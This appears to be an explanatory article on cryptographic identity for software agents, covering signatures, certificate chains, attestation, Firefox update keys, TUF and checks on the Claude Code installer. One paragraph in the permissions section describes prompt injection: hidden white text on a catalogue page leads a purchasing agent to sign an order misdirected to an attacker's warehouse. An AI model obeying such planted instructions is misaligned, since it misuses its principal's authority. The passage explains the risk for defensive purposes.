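# Cryptographic Identity for Software Agents: Signing Keys, Installer Verification and Attestation

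## What keys, signatures and attestations prove

Cryptographic identity for software agents is the use of secret keys, digital signatures and signed statements to establish which program is acting on a network and what code it runs. A software agent is a program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. A simple example is an updater that installs a new browser overnight. The subject has grown because of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. They now carry out transactions and start further agents, mostly without a person watching each step. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. It also reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords that programs present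 to a service. If ten agents share a key, nobody can tell from the service's logs which one deleted a file.

Someone who receives a message or program from an agent may want to know who holds the key that signed it, whether the code is what its maker published, and whether the agent is doing what its principal wants. A valid signature proves only that someone with access to a particular secret key made it, and that person may have stolen the key. Cryptography can also verify the code, provided that the maker has published something to compare it against. It cannot show whether the agent is doing what its principal wants.

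### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives an unrelated one. Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more files than hashes, but finding a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. So a user who hashes a download and gets the hash listed on the maker's website can assume the download matches the maker's file. But an attacker who can replace the file on the website can probably replace the hash listed there too.

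With signatures, the user needs one thing from a safe source, the maker's public key, and can then check any number of files. The maker first generates a key pair. The signing key stays secret, and the public key may go to anyone. From the signing key and a message the maker computes a signature (in practice the program usually hashes the message and signs the hash). The user applies a second function to the public key, the message and the signature, with this rule:

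Accept if Verify(public key, message, signature) = 1.

A signature scheme counts as secure if an attacker who has the public key and signatures on as many messages as they like still cannot feasibly compute a valid signature on a new message. Cryptographers state the required effort in bits, where 128 bits of security means about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best known method. Garrett (2026) writes in *What do we do with keys?* that 128 bits is generally considered the minimum. This definition covers only forgery, so a valid signature does not show that the message is true or that the signer read it.

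### Certificate chains

A public key is a long number, and a verifier needs some reason to connect it with a name. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, for given uses, between two dates. The key that signs a certificate may have its own certificate, so certificates can form chains. A chain ends at a root of trust, a key that the verifier accepts without further proof, usually because it came with the software. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the chains that web browsers use. A certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates, signs a website's certificate with an intermediate key. A root key signs the intermediate key's certificate, and the root certificate ships with the browser.

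The rule for accepting a chain is strict. Write pk₀ for the root's public key and c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the certificates below it, where certificate cᵢ contains a public key pkᵢ and a set of permitted uses Uᵢ. The verifier accepts only if every certificate meets four conditions:

- Verify(pkᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, signature on cᵢ) = 1, so the key one step up really signed it.
- Uᵢ lies within Uᵢ₋₁, so nobody has passed on a permission that they did not have.
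- The present moment falls between the certificate's two dates.
- The issuer has not revoked the certificate.

The message itself must then verify under the last key, pkₙ, and must fall within Uₙ.

The example below includes a key for a "channel", which has several meanings in this field. A release channel is a named stream of versions of one program, such as nightly, beta or stable. A distribution channel is a route through which the program reaches users, such as a package registry or an extension marketplace. Engineers also call the path over which two programs communicate a "channel", though "connection" is less ambiguous. The distinction matters because a file's signature can be checked whichever route the file takes, while encrypting a connection protects the file only until it arrives.

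### A worked example, and three thefts

Suppose a company called Alder makes a purchasing agent called Clerk. Alder's root key certifies a key for the beta release channel, which may certify beta copies of Clerk for orders of up to €1,000. The beta key certifies the key of one copy of Clerk, which works for a bakery and may order up to €500 at a time for the next 30 days. That copy signs a request for a flour mill to deliver 20 sacks to the bakery for €380.

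The mill's server starts with only Alder's root public key. It checks the root key's signature on the beta certificate, the beta key's signature on Clerk's certificate, and Clerk's signature on the request. It then checks the sums (380 is within 500, and 500 is within 1,000), then the dates, then Alder's list of revoked certificates. Every check passes, so the mill ships the flour. The table shows what changes when a thief takes each key in turn.

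| Stolen key | What the thief can sign | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's own key | Orders of up to €500 in the bakery's name, until the certificate expires | An order for €600 fails on permitted uses. Smaller orders pass until Alder revokes Clerk's certificate, and then fail on revocation. |
| Beta channel key | Certificates for any number of made-up copies of Clerk, each good for €1,000 | A certificate for the stable channel fails on permitted uses. Beta certificates pass until Alder revokes the channel's certificate. After that they all fail, those of honest customers included. |
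| Root key | Certificates for new channels with any limits, and false revocation lists | None. The mill has to delete the root key from its own server. |

A signature check can't detect a thief who has stolen the signing key, because the signatures are valid. Protection comes only from revocation and the limits written into certificates, and it gets weaker towards the top of the chain. On the web, the middle of the chain is especially exposed. Garrett explains that a thief with an intermediate key can sign certificates for any domain, while a thief with a website's own key can impersonate only the sites named in its certificate. His example of a compromised intermediate is eMudhra, a certificate company. A notice linked from Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) concerns the compromise of private keys behind eight of eMudhra's intermediate authorities.

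An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires, either by publishing a signed list of revoked certificates or by answering queries about individual ones. When a key is stolen, someone has to notice the theft before the issuer can respond, and the verifier then has to learn of the revocation. A verifier that cannot fetch the list can either reject certificates that may be valid or accept them unchecked. If it accepts them unchecked, a thief who can block the connection can keep using the stolen key. Some systems instead issue certificates that last only minutes or hours, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless without revocation.

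Key isolation, which means keeping keys separate from one another and out of reach of other software, limits in advance the damage a theft can do. Alder might keep its root key on a computer with no network connection and put each channel's key on a different server. Clerk's key could sit in a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that signs on request and does not release the key. Garrett puts the cost of extracting a key from such a chip at a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. An intruder who takes over the program that uses the chip can also misuse the key without extracting it, by having the chip sign anything the program could have asked it to sign.

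Isolation also helps distinguish an AI agent from its copies. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run many copies of it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running instance without binding it to hardware. If Clerk's key were an ordinary file, whoever copied Clerk could copy the key too, and the mill would mistake fifty copies for one agent.

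An attacker can also do harm without any key, by replaying an old request. Someone who records Clerk's request on its way to the mill can send it again the next day, and Verify returns 1 both times because the message and the signature are the same. The usual defence is a nonce, a number that the parties use only once. Clerk can put a random number and the time into each request before signing, and the mill then refuses any number it has seen before and any request more than, say, five minutes old. Or the mill can send Clerk a fresh number and accept only a signature that covers it. The request should also name its recipient. Otherwise a dishonest mill could forward the bakery's order to a second mill, which has never seen the nonce and would deliver another 20 sacks.

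### Attestation

A certificate chain connects a key with a name but doesn't show what code is using the key. For that, a relying party (whoever decides what to do based on a signature or attestation) needs an attestation, a signed statement about how software was built or what code a machine is running. Statements about how software was built, known as provenance, link a package to its source code. For running machines, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published the document as RFC 9334.

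In that vocabulary, the attester is the machine being examined. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself that may include hashes of the code it has loaded. The verifier appraises the evidence by comparing the claims with reference values, such as the hashes of known good versions. It may also use endorsements, in which someone, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to collect and sign claims. The verifier then issues an attestation result, and the relying party applies its own policy to that result to decide what to do. (For signatures, "verifier" has a broader meaning and covers anyone who runs the Verify function.)

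If the flour mill wanted to check that Clerk was running Alder's published code, the server running Clerk would be the attester and the mill would be the relying party. The verifier could be Alder, a cloud company or a program on the mill's own server. The choice matters because a mill that used Alder's verifier would again be taking Alder's word for what Clerk runs.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows it to relying parties. The attester can reuse the result, so a relying party has to check how old it is. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The relying party gets a fresh appraisal, but it also receives the evidence, which may contain private details of the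 machine.

Evidence about a machine, like a certificate chain, needs a root of trust. When a computer starts, code in read-only memory can hash the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader can hash the operating system's kernel before running that. Nothing hashes the read-only code, so the verifier accepts it as the root of trust on the manufacturer's endorsement. Someone with physical possession of a device can attempt attacks that a remote intruder cannot, so a verifier may accept only particular devices in a secure building and refuse others of the same make.

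Even a perfect attestation establishes only that the software's hash matches the one the verifier expects, and published code with a serious flaw will still match. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party that can inform that choice. With AI agents, it is also harder to decide what to hash. Otsuka and colleagues locate an agent's identity in its configuration: the system prompt (the standing instructions its operator gives it), the tools it may use and its credentials, all of which can change while the model stays the same. If the evidence covers the program and the weights but leaves out the system prompt, an operator can rewrite Clerk's instructions and the attestation will look the same.

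### Permission, and an agent that obeys the wrong person

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether to grant it. In the flour example, the certificate chain authenticates Clerk. The €500 limit is a matter of authorisation, and so would be the mill refusing the order because the bakery has not paid its last bill. In their survey of standards, Otsuka and colleagues find authentication more mature than authorisation. OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol for giving a program limited access to an account, handles one step of delegation well. But agents that start other agents need several steps, and each step should narrow the permissions, just as Uᵢ must lie within Uᵢ₋₁. The survey found no deployed standard for checking such a chain of delegation from end to end.

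Narrow permissions matter all the more because an AI agent can go wrong even while it holds its own key and runs its own code. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Suppose an online catalogue page includes a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling purchasing agents to have flour delivered to a warehouse across town. If Clerk obeys, it signs an order with its genuine key for a sum within its limit. The order passes all the mill's checks, and an attestation of the server would pass too, because nobody has altered the code. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority and someone tricks it into using that authority on their behalf.

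An agent can depart from its principal's wishes even without an attacker. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The mill could reduce the risk by delivering only to the address in Clerk's certificate, or by telephoning the bakery about unusual orders. Both measures limit what a valid signature can bring about, but neither establishes whether the bakery wanted the flour.

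### How long a signature scheme lasts

Every check so far depends on nobody being able to compute a signing key from its public key. By December 2026 that had become doubtful for some widely used schemes. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported for The Record that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse said that it concerned algorithms now in use but posed no immediate threat, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer signature and encryption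 schemes that rest on different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that this assurance appears to refer to work Anthropic had already published, not to the secret findings. The two companies say that the secret findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards either.

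None of these statements names the weakened schemes. The US National Security Agency gave operators a list of algorithms to look for, and from it Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem is in 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred larger keys, so the list might look the same without any new attack. The next day, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, which gives Valsorda's inference some support. Garrett observes that Chrome will still trust intermediates with 2048-bit RSA keys, which the standard estimates had rated as weaker than P-256. The resources an attack would need are still not public. A post-quantum scheme is the best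 choice now for a key that must last for years, and Valsorda treats 3072-bit RSA and the larger curve P-384 only as stopgaps.

Long-lived root keys are the hardest to replace. About one in four unexpired web certificates was issued by an authority with a P-256 key, but Hurst calculates that nearly all of them will expire before Chrome's deadline, and their replacements can be signed with stronger keys. A root public key, by contrast, is stored in every verifier that relies on it, including devices whose owners may never update them, and no higher key exists to certify its successor. The old root can sign the new one, but once its signature scheme is broken, an attacker can sign a false successor too. Locking the signing key in a vault does not prevent this, because the attack starts from the public key. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable root remains.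 Adding a strong root therefore does not help until the weak one is removed, since a forger can still use the weak one. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256, Garrett writes, so a device that proves its identity with such a chip needs a new one to move to post-quantum signatures.

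## Firefox: separate update keys for test and release versions

Mozilla signs updates for test and release versions of Firefox with different keys. Unlike Alder in the earlier example, it has no root key above them. Each copy of Firefox comes with an updater, a separate program that replaces the browser's files. Mozilla builds the public keys for that copy's release channel into the updater, and those keys are its root of trust. Mozilla introduced this arrangement on Windows with Firefox 12 in 2012. According to Mozilla's *Software Update:MAR Signing and Verification*, macOS followed with Firefox 40 and Linux with Firefox 42.

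### Three levels of key

Mozilla's *MAR Files* describes the format of the MAR (Mozilla ARchive) files that deliver Firefox updates. A MAR contains new files, or patches to existing ones, and instructions for installing them. A short product information section gives the intended channel and the new version number. Each signature covers every byte of the file except the signatures themselves, so changing the channel name invalidates it.

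Mozilla sorts its signing keys into levels called dep, nightly and release. Dep keys are for builds that it does not intend to ship. According to Mozilla's *Signing*, nightly keys sign the Nightly test version and Developer Edition, which is for web developers. Release keys sign everything on the beta and release channels, so beta users rely on the same keys as release users. These keys also sign everything on the Extended Support Release (ESR) channel, whose versions get security fixes for longer than ordinary ones.

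The levels also determine who can get a signature. One task builds the program, and a separate task asks a signing server to sign it. Only certain branches of the source code may request nightly or release signatures. Before a request goes through, Mozilla's software checks the file's hash and traces the build tasks back to a trusted source tree. These limits matter because, as with a TPM, an intruder who can request signatures does not need to steal the key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat in 2008 got malicious versions of the remote login program OpenSSH signed, although Red Hat believed that the key never left its hardware.

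When Mozilla compiles an updater, the build code chooses a pair of certificates by channel name. Mozilla's *RelEng preparation for updater security enhancements* lists the original rules, which assigned the release pair to release, beta and ESR, the nightly pair to Nightly and related channels, and the dep pair to everything else. The last rule caused a problem for the Tor Project, which builds the privacy-focused Tor Browser from Firefox's code. The Tor Project's *Create a new MAR signing key for ESR60* (2018) explains that its nightly versions used the channel name "default" and so received dep certificates. Updates worked after the developers replaced the dep files with the right certificates.

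Each pair consists of a primary and a secondary certificate, each with its own key. The updater checks the file against the primary certificate and, if that fails, the secondary, and accepts the file if either one verifies it. The secondary key is a backup, so if Mozilla loses the primary key, it can still sign updates that existing installations will accept. The drawback is that a thief needs to steal only one of the two keys to sign an update that passes this check. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the other, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

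These certificates do little more than hold public keys. In Mozilla's *Include certificates inside updater.exe and use them to verify MARs*, the engineer Brian Smith noted that the updater did not check expiry dates. He suggested issuing the certificates already expired, so that nothing could change unexpectedly later. Mozilla therefore has to replace the updater to retire a key. It did this with Firefox 56.0 on Windows and 57.0.4 on Mac and Linux, and made those versions compulsory stops for anyone updating from an older one. An update file signed with the old key delivered an updater containing the new keys. Without that stop, users would have had an updater that rejected every later file.

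### One update, step by step

Suppose that a release installation of Firefox 149 is due for an update. Debian's *updater.cpp*, a copy of that version's source code, shows the order of events:

1. Firefox has downloaded the MAR file, and the updater opens it.
2. The updater checks the signature against the two release certificates.
3. It reads the list of channels that this installation accepts. On Windows and Linux the list is in a settings file called update-settings.ini.
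4. It compares the channel name in the MAR with the list, and the version number in the MAR with its own.
5. If everything matches, it installs the new files.

Write m for the contents of the MAR without its signatures, s for the signature, pk₁ and pk₂ for the two public keys, A for the accepted list and v for the installed version. The rule is:

Accept if (Verify(pk₁, m, s) = 1 or Verify(pk₂, m, s) = 1), and channel(m) ∈ A, and version(m) ≥ v.

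If this installation receives a file signed with a nightly key, neither release certificate verifies it, so the updater stops at step 2 without checking the channel name. A malicious file signed with a stolen nightly key would fail at the same point even if it named the release channel. With that key, a thief can attack people who use Nightly or Developer Edition, but not those on release, beta or ESR.

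To attack Nightly users, the thief also has to deliver the file to them. When Mozilla designed the system, Firefox also fetched a hash of each MAR over an encrypted connection and compared it with the download. A remote attacker therefore needed the signing key and either control of the update server or a fraudulent certificate for it.

A genuine beta update offered to the release installation passes the signature check, because beta and release share keys, but the updater rejects it at step 4 because the name firefox-mozilla-beta is not on the list. In Mozilla's automated test for this case, the updater must report a channel mismatch and leave the installed files unchanged. The name check prevents misuse of genuine update files, but it does not stop someone who has stolen a release key, because they can write any channel name into an update before signing it.

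### Deliberate exceptions

Mozilla's engineers disagreed about whether to check channel names in *Signed MAR files do not protect against a cross-channel update*, a bug report from when they were adding signatures. They were also building a Windows service that could install updates without an administrator's password, and Smith worried that a visitor to a library could use it to replace the library's Firefox with a test version. The release engineers objected to checking channels because they relied on files without a fixed channel, for instance to give beta users the finished version. Brian Bondy, who wrote much of the code, then noticed that if Firefox checked only version numbers, someone could move a release installation to a higher-numbered test version, and it would refuse all release updates for weeks, until the release channel caught up.

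Accepting a list of channels lets Firefox check an update's channel while keeping some flexibility. Mozilla's *UpdateSettings macOS Framework* describes the main uses. Beta users test release candidates, which are builds that Mozilla may ship as the next release. These files have the release channel's name, so a beta installation accepts both "beta" and "release". Installing a release candidate doesn't change the list, and the user goes back to beta updates afterwards.

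The other exception is for people whose hardware or macOS version has reached the end of support. Mozilla usually moves them to ESR with an update that overwrites the list, leaving only "esr". The old list must allow that update. After that, the installation rejects ordinary releases. Mozilla's testers also temporarily replace the list to try updates on a test channel.

Both exceptions for users involve only channels that share the release keys, so Mozilla never has to make a release installation accept a nightly key. Anyone who can write to the installation folder can change the list, but they could also replace the whole browser, as Bondy pointed out when colleagues raised the same worry about certificates.

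### A split needs a verifier that enforces it

Mozilla also signs the Firefox program itself for Windows and macOS, where the operating system checks the signature. According to Mozilla's *Signing Cert Levels and Best Practices*, it has separate Nightly and Release certificates for the Mac, but either is valid for either version. Someone who stole the Nightly certificate could therefore sign a fake release version, and macOS would accept the signature. Separate certificates might still help after a theft, since revoking one need not affect programs signed with the other, but Mozilla suspects that the split makes more work than it is worth.

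How well a maker has isolated its keys therefore depends on which ones the verifier will accept for a given file, and the number of keys is a poor guide to this. The same issue came up in 2026 with the nightly credentials of Cline, an AI coding agent. Android treats an update signed with a different certificate as a different app, so the user has to uninstall the old one and may lose its data. A newer Android signature scheme lets makers change certificates, but older devices do not support it, so Mozilla cannot change its certificates while it supports those devices.

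The same Mozilla guidance suggests revisiting "whether the benefits outweigh the costs" for the MAR keys too, even though the updater does enforce that split. Some of these costs are documented. In 2019, a configuration change set the channel name in the update files for a special build used to find memory errors, but missed the matching entry in the build's list of accepted channels. The updater then rejected genuine updates with a channel mismatch error, as an engineer explains in Mozilla's *Firefox ASan builds unable to update*. On another occasion, Mozilla's build system signed files with a dep key when the updater expected a nightly key.

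Separate keys help only if someone steals a nightly key without also getting a release key, and how likely that is depends on how differently Mozilla protects them. From the start, Smith advised stronger protection for the release keys. But one pool of production machines handles both nightly and release signing requests, so an intruder there might be able to obtain both kinds of signature. Anthropic instead uses one key for both channels of its coding agent, Claude Code. This avoids the work of maintaining separate keys, but a single theft then exposes users of both channels.

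### Old versions and missing updates

In a rollback attack, an attacker offers an old version that has a known security hole but was signed with the right key for the right channel, so its signature is still valid. The first signed MAR files were vulnerable because they contained no version number. Bondy added the version check along with the channel name in Mozilla's *MAR files do not protect against applying an update for the wrong product*.

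The check cannot distinguish between releases with the same version number. Mozilla's *Partial mar files have two channel IDs* includes a printout of the update file for 46.0b1, the first beta of Firefox 46. The version recorded in the file is 46.0, without the beta number. If later betas had the same number, as seems likely, the signed update for the first beta would have passed the check on an installation of the last.

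In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps telling the user's computer that no update is available and waits for someone to find a security hole in the installed version. A version check can't help, because the updater never receives a file to check. When Samuel and colleagues surveyed update systems in 2010, Firefox relied entirely on its encrypted connection to learn whether an update was available. None of the systems they examined used signed files to ensure that this information was reasonably recent.

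Their paper introduced The Update Framework (TUF), a design that other update systems can incorporate. It assigns keys to separate roles. The root role signs a list of the keys for every role, including its own. The targets role signs the hashes and lengths of the available files. The release role, which The Update Framework's *Security* now calls snapshot, signs a list of the current versions of the root and targets lists, so that an attacker can't combine versions that don't belong together. The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement identifying the latest release list.

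Each of these signed statements has an expiry date. An attacker can hide an update by replaying the previous day's timestamp, but once it expires the updater can detect the problem, even though the signature is valid. Samuel and colleagues calculate that if the servers copy files from one another once a day, the timestamp must remain valid for at least one or two days. The root list may remain valid for years. Expiry checks rely on the user's clock, so an attacker who can set it back can make an expired statement pass as valid.

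The paper also works out what an attacker who can answer the updater's requests gains from each theft:

| Keys stolen | Can install malicious software? | Can hide new updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the release, targets or root statement expires |
| Targets | No | No |
| Timestamp and release | No | Until the targets or root statement expires |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Until the root statement expires |
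| Root | Yes | Yes |

The second row understates the risk. The timestamp key has to sign automatically, often on a connected server, and many projects will run the release key the same way. An intruder on that server would have both keys, and Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets key may then be almost the only protection against malicious software. The targets key should therefore stay offline. If someone steals it, the root role can sign a new list of trusted keys that omits it, whereas Firefox needs a new updater to retire a key.

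The constant re-signing is a burden, and not everyone thinks it is worthwhile. Sigstore is a project that provides tools for signing software, and its post *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls re-signing by far TUF's most controversial part, aimed at a "pretty narrow threat model". That criticism may be fair for software that rarely needs urgent fixes, but a user stuck on an old version of a browser is exposed to every security hole that its maker has since announced and fixed.

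### Requiring several signatures

TUF can also require several signatures for one role. In a (t, n) threshold scheme, n people or machines each hold a key, and the updater accepts a statement only if at least t of them have signed it. In these terms a Firefox key pair is a (1, 2) scheme, which protects against losing a key and makes theft easier. If each key is stolen with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least t of them is:

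P = Σₖ₌ₜⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from n. For two of three keys and p = 0.05, this gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, about a seventh of the risk with a single key. The maker can lose one of the three keys and keep signing. Requiring two of two keys lowers the risk from theft to 0.05² = 0.0025, but losing either key stops all signing until the maker replaces it. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and think even a small project can manage two of two.

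The calculation assumes that the keys are compromised independently. If all three are on one build server, and an intruder has a 5% chance of taking it over, the chance of losing two or more is 5%. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together have "the security properties of a single key". Partial separation can also leave much of the risk in place. Suppose that each key has its own 5% risk, and there is a 3% chance that someone breaks into a server that can reach all three. The total risk is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.00725, or about 0.037, and most of it comes from the server. A fault in the software that generated the keys could also weaken all of them, so Samuel and colleagues recommend generating them with different programs.

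Keeping the three keys in different buildings does not help if their holders sign whatever the build server sends them. An intruder who alters the program on that server before it is signed will get all three signatures without stealing a key. TUF does not defend against this, because Samuel and colleagues assume that the software maker handles its own code securely.

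## Claude Code: checking an installer before running it

The Firefox updater can check a new version because the installed copy already contains Mozilla's public keys. Someone installing a program for the first time has no earlier copy, so they must get a public key another way and decide whether to trust it. Anthropic documents how to do this for Claude Code, its coding agent. A fake copy could do a lot of damage, because Claude Code edits files and runs commands with the user's permissions.

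### Checking a release by hand

Anthropic's *Advanced setup* describes the procedure. Each release comes with a manifest, a file called manifest.json that lists a SHA-256 hash for each platform's binary (the compiled program). Anthropic signs the manifest and publishes the signature in a separate file, called a detached signature. To check the signature, the user needs GnuPG, a free program run with the command gpg.

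1. Download Anthropic's public key and import it into gpg's keyring, where gpg stores public keys.
2. Display the key's fingerprint and compare it with the one in Anthropic's documentation. A fingerprint is a hash of the public key, in this case 40 hexadecimal digits long.
3. Download the manifest and its signature, and have gpg verify the signature.
4. Hash the binary and compare the result with the manifest's entry for that platform.

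Write pk for the downloaded key, F for the fingerprint the user trusts, M for the manifest, s for its signature, b for the binary and M[p] for the hash listed under platform p. The rule is:

Accept if fingerprint(pk) = F, and Verify(pk, M, s) = 1, and SHA-256(b) = M[p].

Claude Code has builds for eight combinations of operating system and processor. A single signed manifest lists the hash of every build, so one signature covers them all. If an attacker changes one byte of the Linux binary, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and if they edit the manifest to match, the signature no longer verifies.

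The user should compare the whole fingerprint. An attacker can keep generating keys until the last eight digits of a key's fingerprint match, which takes about 2³² attempts, or 4.3 billion. Matching all 40 digits would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts.

Checking the downloaded binary before running it is safer than checking it after installation. Anthropic gives a command for hashing an installed copy, but if that copy is malicious and has already run, it could have tampered with gpg or the hashing tool.

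As of late November 2026, Anthropic still gave version 2.1.89 as the first release with a signed manifest. Earlier releases have unsigned manifests. An attacker could label a malicious binary 2.1.88 and leave out the signature, so a missing signature doesn't show that a release is merely old.

### Why "Good signature" is not enough

When a signature verifies, gpg prints "Good signature from" and the name on the key. Whoever creates a key chooses that name, so an attacker can make a key in Anthropic's name and get the same line. gpg also warns that nobody the user trusts has certified the key, but by default it prints that warning for any newly imported key, including the real one, so the user needs to check the fingerprint to tell them apart.

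Until recently, the instructions left a gap even for users who compared fingerprints. An attacker could put both Anthropic's real public key and a false one with the same name and email address in the file that users download. gpg would import both keys and list two fingerprints when the user looked up Anthropic's key. The instructions were to confirm that the output "includes" the right fingerprint, which it would. The attacker could then sign a false manifest with the false key, and gpg would report a good signature.

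In October 2026, Anthropic still told users that the comparison at the start confirmed the key was authentic. By late November, it had added a second comparison. After gpg checks the manifest, the user now looks at the "Primary key fingerprint" line, which identifies the key that made the signature. The instructions for Debian and Ubuntu also now specify the "only" fingerprint that gpg should print. Both changes defeat the two-key trick, whether or not Anthropic intended them to.

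### First-use trust

Anthropic serves its public key from the same host as the binaries. An attacker who controls that host can replace the binary, manifest, signature and key together, and the checks will still pass. The key adds little until the user confirms its fingerprint through another source. Anthropic's documentation offers some protection because it is on a different domain, though an intruder with enough access inside the company might be able to change both. A colleague who installed Claude Code months ago is a more independent source for the fingerprint.

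Many people will skip the comparison and keep whatever key they first receive. This is called first-use trust, and it gives some protection. Suppose 1,000 people save Anthropic's key in January, and an attacker takes over the download host for one day in June and publishes a false release signed with a false key. The release fails verification for the 1,000 people who check it against their saved key. Another 20 people install Claude Code for the first time that day and save the attacker's key. Once Anthropic regains control, genuine releases will fail verification for those 20, which may alert them to the problem.

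### The one-line installer and the updater

Anthropic recommends installing Claude Code with a single command, which downloads a script and passes it directly to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The encrypted connection shows that the script came from Anthropic's domain, but nothing else checks it. The shell tries to run whatever the server sends, even if it isn't a script. Anthropic's *Troubleshoot installation and login* covers the error that appears when the server returns a web page instead. A user can read the script first, but the server could send a different one when the user runs the install command.

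*Claude Code Setup* (Nakagami, 2026) reproduces the full script for Mac and Linux as it stood in May 2026. The script fetches the latest version number from the server, downloads that version's manifest and binary, and compares the hashes. If they differ, it deletes the binary and stops. It never downloads the signature. As Nakagami points out, the hash check therefore detects a damaged download but not an attacker who controls the server.

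If the hashes match, the script runs the binary, which installs the version the user asked for. The script always downloads the latest binary because it contains the newest installer. Someone who asks for an older version, perhaps to avoid code that few people have tried, still runs the newest code once.

By October 2026, Claude Code also checked releases itself. Anthropic lists the error "Release verification failed", which means that the install or update command could not confirm that a release was genuine and so installed nothing. The table of errors in the May edition of the troubleshooting guide did not include it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code*, an unofficial changelog, mentions "signed-release enforcement scaffolding" for updates in version 2.1.257, from the start of September.

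Anthropic's guide doesn't explain what this check compares. Some of the error codes begin with "sidecar_fetch_", and a sidecar is a small file that accompanies a larger one, so the program probably downloads a separate signature and checks it. The guide also doesn't specify whether background updates go through the same check as the update command, though they probably do.

The new check does little for a first installation, because the program the script has just downloaded performs the check itself, and an attacker's version would leave it out. For updates, a genuine copy already on the computer can check the next one, as in Firefox. An attacker can still carry out a freeze attack by blocking the signature file, which makes the update fail, leaving the computer on the old version.

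Few people could check every update by hand. Tech Dev Notes counted 77 releases between 11 June and 10 September 2026, nearly one a day. Copies installed with the one-line installer update themselves in the background, so someone who verifies Claude Code may be running a different binary two days later. An organisation that wants to check each version can turn off all updates with the DISABLE_UPDATES setting and distribute the versions it has checked.

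### Package managers and platform signatures

Linux users can instead install Claude Code with a package manager, a program that gets software from repositories and keeps track of it. Anthropic provides signed repositories for apt, dnf and apk. The user approves a public key once, and from then on the package manager checks signatures at every installation and upgrade. It doesn't upgrade Claude Code in the background, so the user has to run each upgrade.

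The one approval is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's apt instructions put the fingerprint check after the command that installed Claude Code, so a user who followed them in order would have checked too late. By September, the check came before the user registered the repository. The apk instructions, in which the user hashes a separate key file, still had the check at the end. dnf downloads the key itself and prompts the user to confirm the fingerprint before it continues, but the user can still agree without comparing anything.

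Claude Code is also available through npm, a package registry for JavaScript programmers. npm automatically compares each package with a hash from the registry, so the user relies on the registry and on the security of Anthropic's account there. The package contains the same binary that the other installation methods provide, and a user who wants more assurance can check that binary against the signed manifest.

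The Mac and Windows binaries have another signature inside the file, in a format the operating system recognises. Apple has also notarised the Mac version. Anthropic gives commands for checking these signatures, but the script Nakagami reproduced doesn't run them. macOS itself checks programs that a browser has marked as downloaded, but curl, which the one-line command uses for the download, normally doesn't add that mark.

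The Mac command has the same weakness as gpg's "Good signature" line. It confirms only that the signature is intact, and an attacker can sign a malicious program too, so the user also has to check that the signer is Anthropic PBC. Unlike the name on a gpg key, this name is evidence of who signed the program, because Apple issues the certificate. Linux binaries have no built-in signature, so Anthropic directs Linux users of the one-line installer to the signed manifest.

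### What each check catches

The table assumes the attacker can deliver files to the user. "Confirmed fingerprint" means the user compared the fingerprint with a copy obtained through a separate channel.

| Attacker | Does the script's hash check catch it? | Does "Good signature" alone catch it? | Does a signature with a confirmed fingerprint catch it? | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
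| Controls the download store, but not the published key | No | Yes | Yes | Mac or Windows signature |
| Controls the whole domain, including the published key | No | No | Yes | Mac or Windows signature, or a key saved earlier |
| Holds the release signing key | No | No | No | Mac or Windows signature, if the thief lacks those keys |
| Offers an old signed version | No | No | No | A version floor |

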